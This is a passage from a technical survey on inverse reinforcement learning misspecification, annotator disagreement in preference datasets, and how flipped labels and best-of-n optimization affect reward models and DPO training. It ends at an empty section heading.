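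The alternative, a measure called STARC, ignores two kinds of change to a reward that never affect how it ranks policies in a given environment. Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps so that the discounted amounts cancel. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. STARC removes the effect of both by replacing each reward with the smallest one these changes can produce. It then scales the results to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as roughly the distance between unrelated rewards, though by their formula unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little as measured by the other, relative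 to the range of possible outcomes, and a large distance guarantees that some such optimisation loses a lot.

Their result on small perturbations applies to every continuous model, meaning one where a small change in reward produces a small change in behaviour. No such model can guarantee that a small error in its predictions won't reverse the inferred goal. The Boltzmann model is one example. Suppose one woman prefers the detour by 0.01 points and another prefers the rug by 0.01. With β equal to 1, the model predicts that the first takes the detour 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one woman for the other, even though the STARC distance between their goals is the maximum possible.

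This case is less serious than it looks, because a woman who barely cares about the rug loses almost nothing if a robot gets her preference wrong. STARC scales every reward to the same length, so it doesn't reflect how little is at stake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such faint rewards are unlikely, but add that setting a minimum size for rewards wouldn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a faint preference look large without changing any choice. A minimum size applied after removing the shaping would exclude these pairs.

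The result on discounting is harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a traveller who can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere first. Say that she is going from home to work and might stop at a bakery. Here are two rewards she could have:

| | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to work directly | 1 | 1 |
| Home to bakery | 0 | 90 |
| Bakery to work, one step later | 0 | −100 |
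| Total for the bakery route if γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the bakery route if γ = 0.88 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose she has the plain reward and a discount factor of 0.88, so she usually goes straight to work. The algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.90. Under that assumption the two rewards predict the same behaviour, so watching her commute cannot distinguish them. If the algorithm settles on the shaped reward, and the routes are then evaluated with her real discount factor, the bakery route scores 2 points and the direct route scores 1. A smaller error in γ can also reverse the ranking if the rewards are larger. With a true value of 0.899, a reward of 9,000 for the first leg and −10,000 for the second puts the bakery route 9 points ahead.

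Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions have consequences, if there is any error in the discount factor, however small, no standard model can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

A wrong belief about the environment has the same effect. In their example, the algorithm wrongly assumes that a grid is slippery, so that an attempted step to the right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 point for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempted step to the right, so they lead to the same behaviour on a slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, a step to the right earns 1 point under the first reward but loses 1 under the second.

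In both examples, the harm depends on how the inferred reward is used. A robot that keeps the assumed discount factor of 0.90 and makes the same commute will still go straight to work, because the error in inferring the reward cancels out when the robot plans with it. The shaped reward does harm once somebody corrects the discount factor, or once the robot is somewhere it can collect the 90 points without losing the 100. Skalse and Abate's longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows that even a correct model of the person can't guarantee that an inferred reward will work in a new environment. This is a serious limit, because a developer who only wanted the old behaviour could have cloned it instead of inferring a reward.

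A wrong temperature, by contrast, adds no error under the STARC measure, because it only rescales the reward, as in the rug example. This result assumes one temperature for all of a person's decisions.

### Whether the worst cases matter

Skalse and Abate make three objections to the encouraging theorem: that the ℓ² distance is misleading, that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. The first objection is correct in general, but it matters little in the experiments, where the parameter was the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad.

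The other two objections are closely related. If two rewards predict the same behaviour, as the plain and shaped rewards do when γ is 0.90, the log-probability curve for each action has the same height at both. If the curve bent downwards everywhere, it would be higher between them. This can't happen for every action at once, because the probabilities add up to 1. So strong log-concavity excludes exactly the pairs of rewards that Skalse and Abate rely on. The theorems don't contradict each other, because the bound of Hong and colleagues holds for sets of candidate rewards without such pairs, while the negative results on discounting and dynamics hold when every reward is a candidate.

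The dispute is then about which set of candidates is realistic. Skalse and Abate concede that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair rules out a guarantee even if the algorithm does well for most rewards. They also accept that restricting the candidates may remove the bad pairs. In the bakery example, if no single reward can be larger than 10 points, shaping can move at most about 10 points between the legs of the trip. An error of 0.02 in the discount factor then changes the value of the bakery route by at most 0.2, which is too little to overcome a preference of 1 point. With such a limit, the effect of an error is again roughly proportional to its size.

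But the algorithm can't find the person's real reward if it lies outside the restricted set, and a developer has no direct way to check whether it does. Limiting the reward to a handful of hand-chosen features may exclude most bad pairs, but a large neural network that can represent almost any reward excludes few of them by itself. The result then depends on which of the equally good fits training happens to find.

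### Wrong assumptions about a person's options

An algorithm can also be wrong about what the person could have done, as with the shortcut behind the sofa that she never knew about. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) tested such errors on grids with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from her list of possible routes, while the robot assumed she had a different list. The paper tested five kinds of mismatch, 24 times each, and measured how much performance the robot lost compared with using the right list. The median loss was zero for all five, so the robot usually did just as well. The mean loss was at most 0.23 points for four of them but 2.06 for the fifth, and the worst single case lost 24.7.

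In that fifth kind, the best route is on the robot's list but not on the person's, and the person has routes that the robot's list leaves out. Suppose both of her routes are bad and she picks the one with slightly less lava. If that is still the longest and most lava-covered route on the robot's list, the robot concludes that she enjoys long walks over lava. The robot can't draw quite the same conclusion if its list includes all of her routes, because it then includes the even worse route she turned down. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. Assuming too many also does some harm, as the unnoticed shortcut shows, but it did less in their tests.

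They also prove that errors about the list can cancel out. If the person would choose the same thing from either list, and each list is as likely to be hers as the robot's, the expected loss is zero. Random mismatches can meet that condition, but mismatches caused by human habits may not. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "end". That restriction alone made the robot lose 0.67 points.

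### When biased people reveal more than rational ones

A person's biases can make their goals easier to infer if the algorithm models those biases correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, and gave the algorithm the correct model of each. In small random environments, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting at which the algorithm learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person.

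A rational person may do the same thing whatever her goals are, so her behavior may reveal little about them. In a driving simulation, drivers had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic the same way under all four, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, which gave the algorithm about as much information as narrowing the four candidates to two. Random slips can also be informative, since how often a person slips shows how strong her preference is.

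The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the algorithm treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward was sometimes worse than a guess made without looking at their behaviour. An approximate model of the bias often avoided most of this loss in accuracy. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough, and mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another still gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

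That last finding is closer to Hong and colleagues' result, in which errors grow gradually, than to Skalse and Abate's proof that the slightest error about discounting can be disastrous. The candidate rewards probably explain the difference. In the random environments, the algorithm chose from a fixed list of 64 candidates, which had rewards in only three states and four possible values for each state, so the list was unlikely to include a disguised reward like the one in the bakery example.

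### Attempts to get around the problem

Three more recent papers work around the dispute without settling it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats both sides' results as evidence that IRL is brittle. It proposes recording people on tasks whose rewards the researchers already know, and using those recordings to train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This method doesn't need an explicit model of human choice, but it works only if people behave on new tasks much as they did on the recorded ones.

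*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives error bounds for a simpler way of computing the reward. The bounds hold only if the assumed model of behaviour is right. If the model is wrong, the method still converges on a definite reward, but it may not be the person's.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tackle the disguised rewards by having the person demonstrate in several environments. If the commuter also has a day off on which the bakery is her last stop, the shaped reward predicts she will rush there for the 90 points, and the plain reward predicts she won't. Their algorithm chooses the most informative environment, and it learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. The guarantees assume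 that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the weights. Under these assumptions, a demonstrator who departs from the assumed model adds an error proportional to how far her behaviour falls short of what is optimal under that model.

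## Measurements of how often annotators disagree with each other and with themselves

The results on random flips assume a known flip rate. In real datasets the rate is usually unknown, because nobody knows the right answer to most comparisons. But researchers can measure how often people agree and, under some assumptions, use that to estimate how many labels are wrong.

### Raw agreement, κ and test-retest agreement

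Suppose Ann and Ben judge the same 100 items. Their raw agreement is the share on which they give the same answer. Some of that would happen by luck, so Cohen's κ (kappa) compares the observed agreement *p_o* with the agreement *p_e* they would reach if each kept their overall mix of answers but handed them out at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Test-retest agreement measures how consistent an annotator's answers are when they judge the same items again later without seeing their first answers.

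| | Ann and Ben: is A or B better? | Ann and Ben: is this answer safe? | Ann and Ann a week later: is A or B better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say A (or safe) | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| Both say B (or unsafe) | 40 | 0 | 41 |
| Answers differ, half each way | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Expected by chance | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| κ | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.72 |

Ann and Ben agree on 80% of the answers, but they would agree on 82% by chance because each calls 90% safe. They never agree on which answers are unsafe. High raw agreement also occurs in practice with a low κ, which corrects for chance agreement. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items for *PairPref* (2026), and one accepted all 200 while the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a κ of exactly 0. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who judged whether points in human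 peer reviews were correct agreed 84.7% of the time, with a κ of only 0.12. A low κ can therefore result from one answer being rare rather than from careless annotators. For comparisons in random order, where A and B win about equally often, κ adds little to raw agreement.

An agreement rate implies a noise rate only under strong assumptions. If every comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong at rate η, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1−η)² + η². Agreement of 80% then implies that each annotator errs 11% of the time, and agreement of 60% implies 28%.

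Both assumptions can fail. Annotators can disagree because their tastes differ, without either being wrong, and they can agree on wrong answers because they share a bias. For example, if Ann and Ben both choose the wrong answer in the same 50 pairs because it sounds more confident, those errors count as agreements.

### Agreement figures, old and new

Early RLHF studies reported agreement of roughly 60 to 77%. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and those in a second group about 77%. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons from 2022. If random slips explained all the disagreement, error rates would range from about 13 to 28%.

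More recent figures vary with the task and show no clear trend. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement was nearly 80% on 300 prompts. AI judges in the same test agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, though they may share the same biases. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, with an average κ of 0.41 and more agreement on law than on the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. This bound is too low, because a model that always picked the majority's choice would match roughly 85% of the individual labels. When one expert dissents, two of the three pairs of experts disagree, but the model misses only one of the three labels.

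Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu also tested how firmly people hold such choices by asking 50 participants to justify each choice on a new page. In four trials per participant, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of these 200 trials, and many went on to praise the answer they had rejected. The answer they had chosen was no longer on the screen, and people may trust a website's record of what they clicked, so the experiment is better evidence that the choices left a weak impression than that the original labels were wrong.

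Experts can disagree more than crowdworkers. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the responses. They disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention deficit disorder. If wrong labels follow the same pattern, an average noise rate would understate how often labels are wrong on the topics where errors matter most.

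The widest gap was on a scale for how clearly a response stated the limits of AI. In 163 of the 170 cases where one psychiatrist gave a 4, another gave a 2. The stricter psychiatrist said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects clinical values and that better measurement can't resolve it. On this scale, however, a rubric that specified whether the reminder was required might have closed much of the gap. Having each psychiatrist compare two responses would also remove any constant difference in strictness, since each would apply the same standard to both. Ratings can therefore make annotators seem to disagree more than comparisons would.

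Averages over many people are much steadier than individual answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves, and the preferences estimated from the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), outside raters who read conversations from PRISM gave almost the same average scores as the original users. High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that everyone shares, because that bias appears in both halves of the data.

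### Why annotators diverge

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the reasons annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for two public datasets, which had previously included only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether one was slightly better, significantly better, or tied with the other. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, counting a difference of 1 as slight and a larger difference as significant.

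"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. One dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge, so the percentages don't measure the proportion of dissenting labels. If each of four annotators independently chose the less popular response 10% of the time, 34% of pairs would be split.

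Zhang and colleagues then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
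| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. The table only partly supports this. Its "errors" are mainly faults in the responses, such as invented facts, which one annotator may miss and another may notice or take more seriously. The study has no category for annotators who misread the question or pressed the wrong key, and could hardly have one, because the text doesn't show such slips. If two responses differ in length and one annotator misclicks, a reader may well attribute the disagreement to length. The classification also involved judgment. When three of the researchers independently sorted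 50 more pairs from each dataset, their κ was just under 0.6.

### How reward models treat contested pairs

A reward model would ideally give two responses similar scores when people are divided between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With majority votes as labels, the model trained on MultiPref gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning on pairs where people agreed and 80% on pairs where they disagreed. For the model trained on HelpSteer2, the figures were 75% and 72%.

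Majority voting explains part of this, since a vote of three to one produces the same label as a vote of four to zero. Training on every individual label should help, because the Bradley-Terry target for a three-to-one split would then be 75%. But it made the MultiPref model's predictions less decisive for both kinds of pair, with the averages falling to 67% for agreed pairs and 66% for diverging ones. The model had apparently not learned to predict which new pairs people would disagree on.

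Their remedy is a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. A response that some people love and others dislike should get a high variance. To train the model, they assume the difference between two responses' rewards follows a bell curve, which they divide into regions. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the area under the curve in each region matches the share of annotators who gave that answer.

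On MultiPref, the distributional model predicted preferences with 66% accuracy, about the same as the standard model. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model identified contested pairs, using the probability that it rated a random contested pair as more divisive than a random pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. The standard model scored 0.46 and the distributional model 0.62. On HelpSteer2, the best distributional model, which predicted the whole spread of 1-to-5 scores, reached 0.65. Distributional models can flag likely disputes for a person to check, but they would miss many and also flag some pairs that annotators agreed on.

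### Asking the same person twice

Asking people to judge the same items again can show whether someone who disagrees with the other annotators holds a steady view, which a single round of judgments can't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer drew on the participant's personal details and the other did not. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again.

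Annotators preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). When their first preference was strong, they repeated it in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when it was slight. The researchers responded by testing their models only on strong preferences.

The sample is too small to give precise figures. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate of consistent answers could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79%, and the estimate is less certain than that because ten people each answered several questions. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, although the Bradley-Terry model predicts it. Some of the 24 changes may not be reversals, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. The result still shows that individual answers can be unstable even when people judge replies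 to their own questions.

Annotators have been more consistent with themselves in other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were. When they rated a pair again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the first. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, at 0.33 for similarity of meaning on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Staying within one point is a lenient test, but you would expect this pattern if each person had a fairly stable standard of their own. If they shared a standard and only made random errors, they would agree with each other about as often as with themselves.

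### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish answers that reflect no preference, a constructed preference or a genuine one. People with no preference, which is called a non-attitude, answer only because someone asked. People with a constructed preference form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so their answer may change with the wording or the occasion. A genuine preference stays much the same when researchers repeat or reword the question. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes from training, interpret constructed preferences with caution and keep genuine preferences, even where people disagree. They treat misread questions separately, as measurement errors.

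Ghafouri and colleagues examined inconsistent ratings in PRISM, where users scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. In 44 cases, someone had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt twice, at least 15 points apart. One user gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed this case and 24 others as absent preferences. They classed 14 as constructed, including one in which a user gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or evasive. Four looked like misreadings, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

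These proportions describe a selected set of inconsistent answers, not PRISM as a whole. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as absent preferences, which follows almost directly from that rule.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The prompts included three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent despite their different wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

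Removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or 11%. Keeping only that half changed 11 verdicts. The published figure of 18.6% for removing inconsistent annotators seems to combine both sets of changes. Each verdict came from repeated samples of five people.

The measure of consistency is also debatable because it doesn't use repeated questions. It divides the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the spread among random sets of the same person's ratings. An annotator who separates mild privacy problems from serious ones can therefore look less consistent than one who gives them all the same score. This may help explain why the "consistent" half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The finding still matters for developers because a filter meant to remove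 noise can shift the verdicts in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### What published noise rates measure

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. Their estimates for other datasets range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 48% for SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained model confidently contradicts, so the labels were compared with a model's predictions rather than with new human judgments.

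A label can differ from a model's prediction because the label is wrong, the model is weak, or people disagree. A figure of 48% is close to what one would expect if the model could hardly predict the labels. Pan and colleagues define a sample as a prompt with a single response, and their 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so the program seems to have evaluated each response separately. But "chosen" only means better than the alternative, so a poor response that beat a worse one has a correct label that looks wrong.

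A low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are good either, because the model may have learned the annotators' bias. In the confidence example, such a program could flag the 10 correct labels among the 60 revealing pairs and accept the 50 wrong ones. Datasets can also look cleaner because their makers removed disputed examples. The standard release of HelpSteer2, for instance, leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

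Comparing the HH-RLHF labels with other people's judgments gives similar numbers, but they measure different things. The labels differ from the researchers' judgments in 37% of cases and from those of Wu's participants in 44%. Neither figure is the labels' error rate, because the researchers and participants also make mistakes. If researchers and annotators made mistakes equally often and at random, 37% disagreement would mean that about 24% of the labels were wrong.

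In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare annotators' choices with written principles. If a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration, for example, an annotator may favour the most accurate answer, the one that refers the user to a doctor, or the one that causes the least anxiety. When such principles conflict, there is no single correct label. There is a stronger case for calling her choice an error when all the principles favour the other answer. Buyl and colleagues report that annotators in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF often use their discretion arbitrarily, so unclear principles don't account for all of the disagreement.

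### Disagreement as error and as information

Treating disagreement as error makes most sense when a question has a checkable answer or when people contradict themselves. For example, an annotator's values don't explain why they would score the same greeting 10 and then 100. Developers who take this view try to reduce disagreement with clearer instructions and screening, or by automatically removing suspect labels.

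The alternative is to keep the disagreement as information about the people who will use the system. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 locally relevant prompts. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each won a majority. For example, one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Training on only one preferred response would discard one of these answers.

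The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. People can also find two answers acceptable but clearly prefer one. Participants' written explanations are stronger evidence, because they often contained coherent local or practical reasons for responses that a single-winner rule would drop.

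Discarding such information can have large effects even if no label is wrong. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a long answer and 40% always prefer a short one. A Bradley-Terry fit to all their labels puts the long answer 0.4 points ahead. With the penalty τ set to 0.1, a system that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving the long one 98% of the time. The reward model has learned the right average, but the 40% who prefer the short answer would almost never get it.

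A developer choosing between the two approaches for a particular dataset would need to know whether dissenters would give the same answer again and whether a clearer question would change their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the more widely used datasets rarely contain two answers from the same person to the same question. As a result, nobody can say how much of the disagreement in most public comparison data is error.

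## Experiments that add errors to preference labels

Nobody knows which labels in a public dataset are wrong, so researchers who want to measure how wrong labels affect training often add the errors themselves. A gold reward model stands in for the human. It scores two answers to each prompt, and the higher-scoring answer counts as preferred. The researchers then flip a chosen share of these labels, train a system on them, and score its answers with the same gold model. Because they know the right label for every pair, they can change the noise rate and hold everything else fixed.

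### How the win rate falls as noise increases

Gao, Alon and Metzler carried out the first systematic study of this kind on language models. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. For each task, a T5 language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to every prompt, and they grouped the answers at random into four pairs. The gold model, a T5 with 11 billion parameters that they had trained on human comparisons for the same task, labelled the pairs. They corrupted these labels in one of three ways (fixed-probability flips, logistic choices or random errors in the scores) at rates from 5 to 50%, then trained the small model on the corrupted labels with DPO.

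The trained model's win rate against its starting point fell faster as noise increased. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still won on more than half of the prompts, so training helped. At 50%, where the labels are pure chance, it won on fewer than half, so training made the model worse. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite error rates of 19 to 37% for crowdworkers on one chatbot benchmark, which would put such data in or near the range where added noise lowers the win rate more slowly.

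At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise did about the same harm. This is surprising because logistic choices and scoring errors mostly mislabel close pairs, where a wrong label should matter less. It may be because few pairs were far apart. A logistic choice at a temperature of about 1 already gave 20 to 30% noise, so the typical pair differed by only about one point on the gold model's scale.

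A heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model did not reduce the harm and sometimes increased it. The same was true of a higher rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

By the rule that flipping labels at rate η multiplies the number needed by 1/(1−2η)², a flipped dataset is equivalent to a clean one (1−2η)² times its size. That is 64% of its size at a flip rate of 10%, 36% at 20%, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. The first ten points of noise therefore reduce the equivalent number of clean labels the most, whereas in the experiment they did less harm than later ones. The rule and the experiment agree if each doubling of the data improves performance by about the same amount. The first ten points of noise are then equivalent to losing about two-thirds of a doubling, the step from 30 to 40% to losing two doublings, and the step from 40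 to 50% to losing all the remaining data. The rule may also explain why training still worked at 45%. The summarisation task had about 93,000 training entries, so with four pairs each, the flipped labels would still be equivalent to about 3,700 clean ones.

### Whether newer and larger models repeat the curve

Two later studies randomly flipped some labels in human or AI-made comparisons and trained newer models with DPO. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*.

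| Win rate after DPO | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Nishimori and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, dialogue | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mixed instructions | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |

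Wang and colleagues' win rates fall faster as noise increases. The older curve steepens in the same way, but more sharply. The first 20 percentage points of added noise lowered win rate by 5 to 9 points, and the next 20 lowered it by 8 to 11. Neither study tested noise rates above 40%, where the older curve was steepest.

The rates in the table also exclude any errors already in the data. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong at random, flipping 20% or 40% of all labels would bring the total error rate to 35% or 45%. On the older curve, going from 35% to 45% corresponds to a drop of more than ten points, so the two studies may differ less than they seem to.

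The much flatter curve from Nishimori and colleagues is harder to interpret, because their judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer rather than with the starting model's answer. If, for example, the starting model already beat the references 75% of the time in dialogue, training on the original labels would have added about ten points to its win rate, and flipping 40% of the labels would have removed half of that gain.

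The same paper includes a test in which every increase in label noise lowered accuracy. A small network learned to pick the larger of two handwritten digits from 10,000 labelled pairs. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 81% when 10% of the labels were flipped, and by another seven or eight points with each further 10%. The network made a hundred passes over its data, while the language models made one. Repeated passes give a network time to memorise individual flipped labels, so the length of training may affect the shape of the accuracy curve as much as the noise rate does.

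Results for larger models are less consistent. When Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on features of the answers, Llama-3.1-8B beat its starting point in 63% of comparisons with 20% of labels flipped and 56% with 40% flipped. Mistral-7B won only 46% and 35%, so training made it worse. Neither model had a run without added flips, so the flips may not be the only cause of these results. Their 1-billion-parameter model, which did nearly as well with 40% of labels flipped as with none, won only 56% with 20% flipped on the same data.

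There is some evidence that larger models tolerate more flipped labels. Im and Li found that Llama-3.2-3B was less robust than Llama-3.1-8B on both persona traits they tested, and that its internal representations of the two groups of statements were closer together.

Reward models show a similar pattern. When Wang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 20 answers, raising the share of flipped labels by 20 percentage points lowered the win rate by 2 to 8 points, and raising it by another 20 lowered the win rate by a further 7 to 13. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with arbitrary ones. A reward model scored 80% on RewardBench, a standard test, with a quarter of the labels replaced, 76% with half replaced and 53% with all replaced. About half of the arbitrary labels would still favour the right answer by chance, so replacing half the labels corresponds to a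 flip rate of roughly 25%. These newer experiments therefore support the older finding that performance falls slowly at first as errors are added.

There is less evidence about the steepest part of the curve, because the newer studies of win rates stopped at 40% flips. Im and Li tested up to 50% flips with Llama-3.1-8B, but they measured how accurately the model ranked new pairs, not how well it wrote. For the trait whose two groups of statements were further apart, accuracy held up longer and then fell more steeply as flips neared 50%, which resembles the older curve.

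### How optimization enlarges an error in the reward

One of Wang and colleagues' results goes beyond a loss of benefit. With 40% flips, the Qwen reward model's favourite among 20 dialogue answers won only 44% of comparisons with the starting model's ordinary answer, so selecting by reward did worse than not selecting. The method they used, best-of-*n* sampling, is the simplest way to see how optimization can do this:

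1. The starting model writes *n* answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores each of them.
3. The user receives the answer with the highest score.

The language model itself doesn't change, and a larger *n* means stronger optimization. To measure how far the choice moves the output from the starting model, rank all possible answers by score and let *u* be the share that a given answer beats. The answer outscores its *n*−1 rivals with probability *u* to the power *n*−1, so best-of-*n* returns it *n* times that probability as often as the starting model writes it. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the returned answers gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

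$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 3.6 for *n* = 100 and 8.4 for *n* = 12,500.

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains an invented quotation, and that the reward model mistakenly scores such answers above all others. A user who gets a single answer will almost never see one. The chance of seeing one rises to 1% with best-of-100, about 10% with best-of-1,000, and 71% with best-of-12,500. The reward model's average error is tiny and stays the same throughout, but stronger optimization is more likely to select one of the few answers that the model overrates.

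Random flips make mistakes of this kind more likely, even though they average out elsewhere. A training set of 46,000 pairs contains 92,000 answers, so about nine would have an invented quotation. If 25% of labels flip at random, the chance that most of those nine labels favour the invented quotation is 5%. Among a hundred equally rare flaws, about five would look like merits. For a flaw that appears in a thousand pairs, the chance that most labels are wrong is practically zero. Random flips are therefore most likely to mislabel the rarest features, and strong optimization can make those features common.

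### Overoptimization with clean labels and with flipped ones

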